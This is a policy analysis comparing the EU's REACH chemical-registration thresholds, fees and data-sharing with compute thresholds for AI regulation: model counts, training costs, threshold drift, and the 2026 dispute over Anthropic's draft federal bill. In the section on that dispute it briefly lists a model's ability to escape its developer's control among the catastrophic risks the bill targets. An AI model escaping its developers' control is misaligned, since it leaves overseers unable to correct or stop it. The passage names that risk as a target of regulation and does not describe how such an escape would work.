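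The Commission raised the standard fees by 19.5 percent in November 2025, through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025). It gave inflation from 2021 to 2023 as the basis for the increase, and noted that ECHA's fee income had become lower and less predictable since the last registration deadline. SMEs' fees did not rise. The new fees for joint registration are:

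| Tonnage band | Large company | Medium | Small | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10, without full data | €1,558 | €848 | €457 | €65 |
| 10–100 | €4,190 | €2,279 | €1,227 | €175 |
| 100–1,000 | €11,204 | €6,094 | €3,282 | €469 |
| 1,000 or more | €30,202 | €16,428 | €8,846 | €1,264 |

The increase can have affected few companies in the lowest band, where hardly any substances have the lighter file. SMEs get generous discounts, but only on the fees, which are the smaller part of the bill. A micro company at 10–100 tonnes pays about €4,000 less in fees than a large one, while its equal share of the testing costs in the example above was €42,750.

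The same regulation changes how companies prove their size. Until now, they have declared it when submitting a dossier, and ECHA has checked afterwards, often after long correspondence. From 5 February 2027, a company that wants a discount must apply with supporting documents at least two months before it registers. ECHA's decision will be valid for three years, and ECHA may charge for the check if it finds that the company is not an SME. This is fairer to firms that declare their size honestly, but a small importer will have to plan two months further ahead.

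A foreign producer that appoints an only representative can give the composition of its product to that representative without revealing it to customers. The fee discount for small firms depends on the producer's size, so a multinational can't get it by appointing a two-person consultancy.

The arrangement does not always lower the total cost. Suppose a producer in India supplies eight European importers with 3 tonnes of a pigment each. If the importers register separately, they are all in the lowest band and can share €37,000 of tests, or €4,625 each. A single representative would be responsible for all 24 tonnes, which falls in the next band and needs €171,000 of tests, or €21,375 per importer if the producer passes on the cost. Regulators would get more data, matched to the total quantity entering the EU, but the producer may decide that selling in Europe is not worth the expense.

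### What AI developers could share

All these arrangements depend on the companies selling the same substance, which can be hard to establish even for chemicals. Plant extracts and petroleum products, for example, vary from batch to batch. The European Commission commissioned a review of 223 complex registered substances, which showed that companies could usually tell whether their substances were the same, but that the criteria had to differ between sectors. Groups of registrants now describe the range of compositions that their shared data cover. In 2016, ECHA still asked for more information about a substance's identity in 70 percent of its 152 decisions on dossiers.

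No comparable description exists for AI models, so a regulator could not tell in advance whether two were similar enough to share a result. However, companies running exact copies of one downloaded model could share most of an evaluation, although each would still have to consider its own safeguards and the tools it connects to the model.

Developers of different models can share methods. Suppose an evaluation costs M to design, including the questions and software, and R to carry out on one model, including the experts' time. A developer working alone pays M + R. If n developers share the method, each pays

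M ÷ n + R

If ten developers share a design cost of €900,000 and each pays a running cost of €100,000, each developer's bill falls from €1 million to €190,000. If the design cost is €100,000 and the running cost is €900,000, the bill falls only to €910,000. These figures are invented, but they show that a regulator would need to know how costs divide between design and running before relying on cost sharing. An automated test with a fixed list of questions is closer to the first case. A study in which specialists spend weeks trying to misuse a model is closer to the second. For a chemical, the running cost is almost zero for every registrant after the first.

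Fixed costs may be a worse problem for small AI developers than they were for small importers. A bill of €910,000 is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns €500 million a year and 18 percent for one that earns €5 million. A compute threshold applies equally to both unless the law adds a revenue test, as California's does.

### Dropped products and trimmed volumes

ECHA had expected companies to register about 25,000 substances for the last deadline, but they registered 10,708. The forecast came from a model that the European Commission had built by 2006 using older surveys, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that REACH drove 14,000 chemicals off the market. ECHA and Cefic both said there was "no need to panic" because the estimate described the market of more than 15 years earlier, according to the Food Packaging Forum (2018).

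There is better evidence that companies dropped some products. In the consultants' 2015 study, about 30 percent of those who answered an online survey had seen a substance withdrawn. They usually found another supplier or changed their product's recipe. Companies told the researchers that they had dropped low-volume, low-value substances, as the break-even formula predicts, along with products near the end of their commercial life and some with worrying hazards.

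The online survey was open to anyone, and companies that had lost a supplier may have been keener to answer. The 30 percent refers to firms that had experienced a withdrawal, so it does not show how many substances disappeared. Before the 2018 deadline, a study for ECHA found that SMEs were considering smaller product ranges and lower production to avoid registering, according to The Rose Sheet's *Never Mind IUCLID*. After the deadline, CIRS's *Data Analysis of REACH Registration from 2010-2018* reported that many companies had trimmed their ranges for business reasons, but it gave no number.

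Companies have a strong incentive to keep volumes below a tonne. A company that imports 1.2 tonnes a year at a margin of €1,000 a tonne loses €250 a year by cutting back to 0.95 tonnes, and it may avoid €37,000 of tests. At the ten-tonne threshold, a company with the same margin that cuts back from 11 tonnes to 9.9 loses €1,100 a year and avoids €134,000 of tests. Only companies that plan to grow, or that can share the cost with other registrants, have much reason to cross either threshold.

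The evidence on firms leaving the market is mostly concern about what might happen. The consultants reported fears that higher costs would force out smaller firms or deter new ones, and concluded that SMEs had felt the costs more acutely than large companies and seen few benefits. The Commission's 2013 review of REACH had linked registration costs to higher prices and to sales becoming concentrated in fewer companies. These findings do not include a count of closures. About two-thirds of the firms surveyed for the 2015 study saw no effect on their ability to compete internationally.

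The effects on new products were mixed. Nearly half of the companies sampled had moved research staff or money to compliance, and about a third said they took longer to bring products to market. In the telephone survey, 26 percent reported more research and development. Some of that work was finding replacements for regulated chemicals, though, and many firms did not think it made them more competitive.

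Whether a withdrawal is a loss depends on the reason for it. The law works as intended when a company drops a carcinogen because it does not want to document the risks. But if a company drops a harmless dye because it sells only two tonnes a year, too little to justify registering it, customers lose a product and nobody is safer. They may even switch to a more hazardous substance that sells in larger amounts and already has a dossier.

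### What the low floor gained

The clearest benefit of the one-tonne floor is the dossiers on the 5,744 substances that, by the Commission's 2020 review, had full registrations only at 1–10 tonnes. Authorities would have received none of these dossiers with a 10-tonne floor.

Of the 294 carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants registered at 1–10 tonnes, 85 had no safety report from a larger supplier, so the small-volume registrations were the main source of information on them. Authorities may have known about some of these hazards before REACH, so 85 is an upper limit on the number of substances in this group whose hazards the low floor uncovered.

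Across all tonnages, registration led companies to give more than 700 substances a stricter classification for cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. The European Commission attributed this more to a better understanding of hazardous components and impurities than to new experiments. If that is also true at low tonnages, much of the benefit came from making companies find out what was in their products, which usually costs far less than animal testing. That would support a low floor with light duties.

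The Commission also hired consultants to estimate whether the benefits of stricter rules at 1–10 tonnes would exceed the costs. They expected this band to contain more than 100 substances whose ability to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm was still unknown, and calculated that requiring safety reports for them would bring a net benefit of about €16.4 million. Another study found that the benefits exceeded the costs under all six options it examined for requiring more data. The Commission was cautious about that result because the study might have underestimated the costs and overestimated the data's value to customers. Before going further, it wanted to know whether small firms could afford the tests.

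The best before-and-after evidence on REACH does not cover the lowest tier. Researchers scored data quality and risk for a set of reference chemicals before REACH and again ten years later, and found that data quality had improved and risk scores had fallen. But the 94 chemicals they examined in detail had high or medium volumes or were already known to be of high concern. ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions* estimates that the benefits to society of restricting hazardous chemicals are at least four times the costs, and include about €2.1 billion a year in health benefits. Registration data can help authorities decide what to restrict, but the estimate covers restrictions on substances of any tonnage and does not separate out the contribution of small-volume dossiers.

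### South Korea raises its floor

South Korea first set a lower threshold than Europe for new substances, then raised it. Its chemicals law, often called K-REACH, originally required companies to register existing substances from one tonne a year but new ones from 100 kilograms. Japan's trade ministry, METI, had objected to the lower figure, arguing that quantities under a tonne posed little risk.

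Korean firms complained about the cost. Registering one substance could cost from tens of millions to hundreds of millions of won and require up to 47 kinds of documents, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea’s chemical laws criticized for undermining small businesses*. The newspaper described a small dye and pigment maker in Ansan whose Japanese partner had proposed developing new flame retardants and other additives. The firm declined because testing and registration might have cost more than its annual profit.

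President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced a higher floor for new substances in August 2023. Yoon argued that Korea should repeal or revise rules that were unreasonably stricter than those of other countries, and cited the EU's one-tonne floor (Enviliance, *Forth Regulatory Innovation Strategy Meeting held relaxing threshold for new chemical registration*, 2023). The government particularly wanted to help semiconductor and electronics companies bring products to market sooner. The National Assembly passed the change on 9 January 2024 (Enviliance, 2024), and the floor rose to one tonne on 1 January 2025.

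Europe had made a larger change in the same direction when REACH raised the threshold for new substances from 10 kilograms to one tonne. The European Commission estimated when it proposed the law that this would save about €100 million.

The Korean government expected its change to save about 700 companies a total of 200 billion won by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *New Chemical Substances Under 1t Do Not Require Registration*. That is about 290 million won (roughly $220,000) per company, which is plausible if a typical company avoids registering one or a few substances. The forecast comes from the government that wanted the change, and it covers only the savings.

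Companies below the new floor must still notify the government of a new substance, as those below 100 kilograms already did. The notification must now include reasons for the hazard classification, according to CIRS's *South Korea Updates K-REACH Regulations*, and the environment ministry has published information on these substances since August 2025. ChemRadar's *South Korea Adjusts Volumes of New Substance Notification under K-REACH* explains that officials also review the notifications and treat a new substance as hazardous until its hazards are known. Korea thus gave up test data on new substances sold in amounts between 100 kilograms and a tonne, but kept a record of what they are and who sells them.

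## How many models and developers each compute level catches

Over a decade, 13,620 companies registered chemicals under REACH. By mid-2025, only twelve developers were known to have trained a model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The number of developers is likely to rise, because computing gets cheaper every year while the threshold stays the same.

### Models and developers

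Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a large public database of AI models and their training compute. The table below draws mostly on its data.

| Training compute above | Models | Developers | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | About 491 | Not counted | Spring 2026 |
| 10^24 | Roughly 100 | Not counted | Mid-2025 |
| 10^25 | 33, plus 22 possible | 12 | Mid-2025 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 | Mid-2025 |

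The number of models above the lowest level, 10^23, has risen quickly. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81, from 18 countries, and another 86 that might qualify. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 by May 2025. Epoch's file of large-scale models has about 491 rows, according to a student project, *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*. Part of the increase probably comes from Epoch adding older models, so it overstates how fast developers were releasing new ones.

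The 2025 figure of about 100 models above 10^24 is a rough interpolation. It is the geometric mean of the counts above 10^23 (324) and above 10^25 (33). The same calculation comes fairly close for the end of 2023, giving about 15 models above 10^24 when the actual count was 19. The 2023 counts, from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), were 54 models above 10^23, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. They cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train.

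OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five) trained more than half of the 33 models above 10^25. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu trained two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco one each. A regulator would therefore have had up to 33 models to assess but only twelve companies to oversee. Some of those companies might have no obligations under the AI Act, which does not cover, for example, a model that its developer offers only in China.

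The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 may fall below 10^26, because Epoch AI thinks its figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

Epoch counts a model and its later refinements once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. It also includes only publicly known models. California's SB 53 applies to a developer once it starts a large enough training run, even if it never releases the model, so Epoch's count could miss developers that the law covers.

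### How many of the figures are estimates

Inflection-2 is the only one of the 33 models above 10^25 whose developer reported the total directly. Epoch included the other 32 based on estimates or judgement. Eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch included these eight because they performed well and their developers had enough chips for a run of that size.

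When a developer has published enough about a model's design or hardware, Epoch estimates training compute with the standard methods. For many recent models it lacks those details, so it estimates compute from test scores instead. For each test, it fits a curve of score against training compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. Its final estimate is the median across all the tests.

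Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute is known, leaving each one out of the curve in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Of the 25 models on the list with numerical estimates, 12 are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. Not all of those estimates come from test scores, and some are much more accurate than that, but the total of 33 could easily be off by several models.

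The uncertainty can be much larger for individual models. In its wider database, Epoch AI labels figures "Speculative" if they may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Researchers can use such figures to follow the industry as a whole, but a regulator needs records from the developer, or from the company that rented out the chips, to know whether that developer has crossed a threshold.

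### What each level costs

The cost of the computing for a training run is

cost = C ÷ (3,600 × s) × p

where C is the number of operations, s is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, and p is the price of a chip for an hour.

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the usual precision. Epoch AI found that training runs reach 20 to 60 percent of the rated speed. At 40 percent, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

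Epoch estimates that each chip costs $24,000 to $48,000 to buy, including its share of the server and network, and assumes that hardware loses 36 percent of its value each year. A $36,000 chip would lose about $13,000 in its first year, or $1.48 an hour if it ran constantly. Electricity, buildings and maintenance add to that, so $2 an hour is a reasonable round figure.

Newer chips provide more computing performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, which compounds to a factor of 3.3 over three years.

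| Training compute | H100 hours | Cost at 2023 value for money | Cost at late-2026 value for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $140,000 | $42,000 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.4 million | $420,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | $4.2 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million | $42 million |

The last column assumes that running costs have fallen as fast as hardware prices. A developer renting chips during a shortage would pay more. Costs would also double if the chips reached only 20 percent of their rated speed. Both columns leave out salaries, data, failed attempts and the many small experiments that come before a large run.

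Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a rough check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch estimated from test scores that training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $50 million at the older prices.

At late-2026 prices, 10^23 operations, the AI Act's lower level, cost about as much as the €37,000 estimated for REACH's most basic set of tests. A developer at that level may therefore spend as much on documentation as on computing. A run of 10^26 operations costs less than a tenth of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. Heim and Koessler argued that anyone who can afford a large training run can also afford the safety tests. That becomes less true of any fixed threshold as the cost of reaching it falls. At the current rate, that cost falls by about a third a year, or tenfold in just under six years.

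### The 2025 forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each level by the end of 2028. They first estimated the total amount of computing the AI industry would do, and then how many models of each size that total would allow.

Past data suggested that the industry's computing was growing 6.3-fold a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times as much weight, for a rate of about 4.1-fold. They assigned 40 percent of the industry's computing to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. The rest would go to running models, research experiments and other work.

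They then assumed that the largest run each year would use between 5 and 50 percent of that training compute. They divided the compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of the compute and those in the next tenfold range took about 9 percent. A program filled each range with models of random sizes until the compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times with varied assumptions.

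This pattern implies that each tenfold range of compute gains about the same number of new models a year. Each range gets ten times as much total compute as the one below it, but each model in it also uses about ten times as much.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
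| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The first number in each cell is the median, and the bracketed range covers the middle 90 percent of results. The totals are cumulative, so they include models that developers will have withdrawn by then.

A threshold of 10^25 would catch more than six times as many models as one of 10^26 at the end of 2025, about three times as many at the end of 2026, and only about twice as many by the end of 2028. The ratio falls because the newest models pass both thresholds, so the two totals increasingly include the same models.

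The doubling is probably also an underestimate. The forecast relies on notable models, and small models often don't qualify. Epoch AI reported that of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in 2025, only 84 were notable and had compute estimates. A model trained with 10^25 operations was near the top of the field when Kumar and Manning wrote, but they expect the largest runs to be about a thousand times that size by the end of 2028. Models near 10^25 will then be as ordinary as those near 10^23 were in 2025, and a count of notable models will miss many of them.

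The number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models. In mid-2025, developers with models above 10^25 had an average of 2.75 such models each. At that ratio, 165 models would come from 60 developers. The actual number of developers is likely to be lower, because companies already above the threshold keep releasing new models.

Kumar and Manning tested their method by "forecasting" model counts for 2020 to 2023, and their ranges included every actual value. However, they had fitted the method to data that included those years, and some ranges were wide. For models above 10^23 in 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

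A month later, Epoch AI published a forecast that started from spending on the largest training run instead of the industry's total compute. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 under pessimistic assumptions about investment and competition, and 528 under optimistic ones.

### What has happened since

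Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 10^25 FLOP was 23 models by the end of 2024, and Epoch's list had 24. The list reached 33 by mid-2025. If it had grown by nine again in the second half, it would have ended the year at 42, close to the median forecast of 45.

The expected growth above 10^26 is less evident. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. That is only slightly above its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

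Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why the largest runs stopped growing for a while. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, was the first numbered GPT model to use less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably for months, while customers were using many of the rest. Developers had also found that they could improve existing models through reasoning training at a small fraction of the cost. Josh You did not expect another pre-training run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

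That shortage has eased. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity reached the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of these chips could work on one model, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days and 10^27 in about 17. Five percent of them could complete about ten runs of 10^26 operations in a year. Some of those runs might be experiments that nobody outside the company hears about.

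The known record may therefore have stalled because developers disclose less. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. This is a round number from a political argument, but it is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median of two models above 10^27 by the end of the year. Their median of 24 models above 10^26 is harder to check because most developers likely to have trained them do not publish their compute totals.

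### How a fixed threshold drifts

Epoch AI still puts growth in training compute for leading language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, and its September summary gives a range of four- to sixfold. For AI models since 2010, it puts growth at 4.4-fold a year. At fivefold growth, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold about every 17 months.

The table shows how much training runs would grow over the seven and a half years between REACH's first and last registration deadlines.

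| Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | About 1,000-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 33,000-fold |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 175,000-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 690,000-fold |

REACH's tonnage bands could stay the same from the first deadline in 2010 to the last in 2018 because chemical production grew much more slowly than fivefold a year. One tonne of a chemical was still a small amount in 2018. At the fivefold rate, a company that made 1,000 tonnes of a solvent at the first deadline would have made 175 million tonnes at the last.

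Growth in training compute has probably slowed recently, which an average since 2020 can hide. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If the largest models now take 10^27, training compute has grown 48-fold in less than four years, or a little under threefold a year.

A return to fivefold annual growth would also be hard to sustain. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. A training run that grew fivefold a year would double its share of that new supply annually. Longer runs also account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027, though they could then use more chips at once. The 2.5-fold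 row in the table is therefore a reasonable guess for a period of slower growth. Even at that rate, a fixed threshold would be badly out of date before a REACH-style phase-in ended.

At the end of 2023, the largest known model, Google's Gemini Ultra, had taken about 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of that, and four notable models were above it. No model had reached 10^26. If the largest training runs now use 10^27 operations, the EU's threshold is a hundredth of their size and 10^26 is a tenth.

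Whether this drift is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. Kumar and Manning point out that the risk could come from a model's absolute abilities or from its position relative to the leaders. If the risk comes from absolute abilities, a fixed threshold should keep catching the same kinds of models, because a model that can help design a pathogen does not become safer when someone else trains a bigger one. If the worry is abilities that nobody has studied yet, only the newest and largest models matter, and effort spent on the others that a fixed threshold catches is wasted.

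Progress in algorithms is a reason to lower the threshold, because it lets developers train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of that progress ranging from 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, the EU would have to cut its threshold from 10^25 FLOP to between 1.7 × 10^24 and 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP over three years to keep catching models of the same ability, although the current threshold already applies to more developers each year.

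Heim and Koessler accept that there are reasons to raise or lower a threshold. It should rise if regulators learn that the models just above it pose little risk, or if it starts to burden developers with few resources. They add that the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and failures, neither of which depends on the size of training runs.

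### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A relative threshold moves automatically. Kumar and Manning describe one version, in which a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months. Any model trained in the next three months would be covered if it used at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The advantage of setting the threshold relative to the largest model is a steady workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, from 2025 to 2028. Narrowing the range to a factor of about three would catch six to eight, and widening it to about 30 would catch 20 to 24. The actual count within a factor of ten rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, so the number could still vary a lot from year to year.

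One company's decision can also move the threshold for all the others. Before xAI released Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch's list was Gemini Ultra, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1-405B would have been well above the threshold in one quarter and below it in the next, though just as capable. Only six of the 25 models on the list with numerical compute estimates reach 4.6 × 10^25.

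A developer also has trouble planning around a threshold that may move during training. With fivefold annual growth, the threshold more than triples over a nine-month run. The regulator could avoid this by applying the threshold in force on the day a run begins. It would still need to know the size of the largest run, and the companies that know have commercial reasons to keep it secret. If the regulator relied on public estimates, the threshold would differ by a factor of two depending on whether it put the current record at 5 × 10^26 or 10^27.

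Epoch AI uses another relative definition in its own research, where a frontier model is one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out. This controls the number of models caught even more tightly, but a developer can't know its model's rank until its rivals have announced theirs.

### Review and the power to amend

California uses a fixed threshold with an annual review. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. It collected public comments until June 2026.

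Those last criteria favour a fixed number over a relative one. The review lets California correct the number later, but the department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature then has to pass a bill. If lawmakers amended SB 53 in 2027 and the change applied from January 2028, the law would have been in effect for two years. In that time, the largest runs would have grown 25-fold at the fivefold annual rate, or about sixfold at the slower one.

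The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 without a new law. It does this by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Kumar and Manning note that the Commission can move the threshold up or down. This procedure is faster than California's, but the Commission has no deadline for using it, and Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so.

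If the Commission raises the threshold, it releases companies that have already paid to comply, and may miss efficient models that are as capable as larger ones. If it lowers the threshold, it brings in smaller developers who planned their training runs under the old rule. Leaving the threshold alone avoids these problems for a while, but the list of regulated models grows each year. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could also keep the threshold and lighten the duties for less risky models, but identifying those models would take more staff.

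Setting a review date would not guarantee that the review happens on time. The Commission's review of safety reports for low-tonnage chemicals came six years late. Even if training runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would become more than 200 times as large in six years.

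## The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26 operations

In autumn 2026, American arguments about fixed thresholds centred on a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The bill would regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this was far below the compute used to train the leading models and would burden startups. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that a threshold of 10^26, the level in California's SB 53, would miss powerful models. The bill's reach depends at least as much on how it treats a developer's revenue and spending as on the compute threshold, though both men argued mostly about compute.

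### Whom the draft bill would bind

Politico published a leaked copy of the draft on 16 October. Anthropic had set out the ideas behind it in June. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer also earns over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

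Those that did would have to test their models for catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the results, along with regular reports on the company's overall risk. At least one independent evaluator would review this work. The companies would also have to protect their whole development environment against theft, including by foreign governments.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". McCandlish also says the proposal covers only large developers. If the draft keeps the June tests, as both statements imply, it would not bind a startup with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, however much compute the startup used.

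The table applies the June tests and SB 53 to five invented companies.

| Company | Largest model | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $40 million in revenue and $60 million in AI research | 3 × 10^25 | None | None |
| Software company with $800 million in AI revenue | 3 × 10^25 | None | Full |
| Small lab with $50 million in revenue and $400 million in AI research | 2 × 10^26 | Short report on each new model, incident reports | None |
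| New lab with no revenue and $2 billion in AI research | 2 × 10^26 | Short report on each new model, incident reports | Full |
| Industrial group with $50 billion in revenue, of which $100 million is from AI, and $400 million in AI research | 2 × 10^26 | Full | None |

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but its tests leave out two companies that California covers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress passed it with the June tests, the small lab in the third row could therefore lose its current duties.

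AI safety advocates attacked the draft for other reasons. Hashim wrote that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised revisions within days. Cimino said the company would rewrite the part on state laws.

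### How far 10^25 is below the leaders

Sacks responded to the leak on 17 October by posting "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" on X. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. By then the argument included the point that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

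The number is about right, although the gap is only fiftyfold when measured against Grok 4, the largest known training run.

But a model trained with a hundredth of the compute is not a hundredth as dangerous. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach the same abilities. At the rates Epoch AI cites, 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year, developers would need about three to eight years to match today's 10^27-operation model with 10^25 operations. A threshold at 10^25 is therefore early for abilities that only the largest models have in 2026, but a law passed now could still be in force when much smaller models have them.

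Sacks also assumes that the rules should apply to whoever is ahead. Anthropic's proposal instead focuses on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, find flaws in critical software, escape its developer's control or speed up AI research in ways that worsen the other three risks. As an example, Anthropic cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. If models just above 10^25 operations can do none of these things, Sacks is right that testing them for catastrophic risks would waste money. Test results for models between 10^25 and 10^26 would be better evidence on this than any comparison of compute.

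### Startups and fixed costs

Sacks predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is believable if the compute threshold is considered alone. The estimate given earlier puts the cost of 10^25 operations at about $4.2 million at late-2026 prices, and three more years of the same hardware progress would lower it to about $1.3 million. A startup with ordinary venture funding could then afford such a run, though many would still build on other companies' models.

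The money tests change the prediction a great deal. A startup with $20 million in AI revenue that tripled it every year would reach $540 million after three years, but few companies grow that fast. Inflation also weakens the revenue test much more slowly than falling computing costs weaken the compute threshold. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million loses half its value in about 23 years, while the cost of 10^25 operations halves in less than two. The bill would eventually cover most large AI companies that train their own models, including some far behind the leaders.

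Companies that adapt someone else's model are harder to classify. Suppose a software company with $600 million in AI revenue downloads a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it. If the law attributed all the original compute to the company, even slight fine-tuning would be enough for the law to cover it. The European Commission addressed this with its one-third test, and an American law would need something similar to exclude companies that do little training themselves.

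Sacks also objected that richer companies can absorb the costs more easily, so safety rules would help them against their rivals. EconoTimes connects this to his earlier argument that small, specialised models put pressure on the leading companies by offering lower prices and quicker responses. Small importers' experience under REACH supports the general point, but the objection applies only to companies that have to pay. Anthropic would have these costs, but startups below both monetary thresholds would not.

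The objection is stronger for companies just above the financial thresholds. A company with $500 million in revenue would have the same duties as one with a hundred times as much. Some costs would be lower for a company with fewer models and staff, but a secure data centre is not much cheaper for a smaller company.

Amodei had answered the charge of self-interest in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue or spending. The exemptions support his claim for startups, but less well for a mid-sized rival, which would go from no duties to all of them in the year it passed $500 million. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has interests in how the law treats young companies.

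### Claude models below 10^26

McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has its own records, so the statement is better evidence than outside estimates, even without figures for individual models.

SB 53 has a gap in its reporting rule, which requires a frontier developer to publish a report only on new models that were themselves trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could therefore be a large frontier developer under California law and still have no legal duty to report on most of its releases. It publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but another company in the same position could stop.

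How serious the gap is depends on which models McCandlish meant. Developers usually sell models in several sizes, and the small, cheap ones can make up most of the releases. If the strongest Claude models of 2026 were all trained with more than 10^26 operations, California's threshold covered the most important models. If one of the strongest was trained with less, McCandlish's objection is serious.

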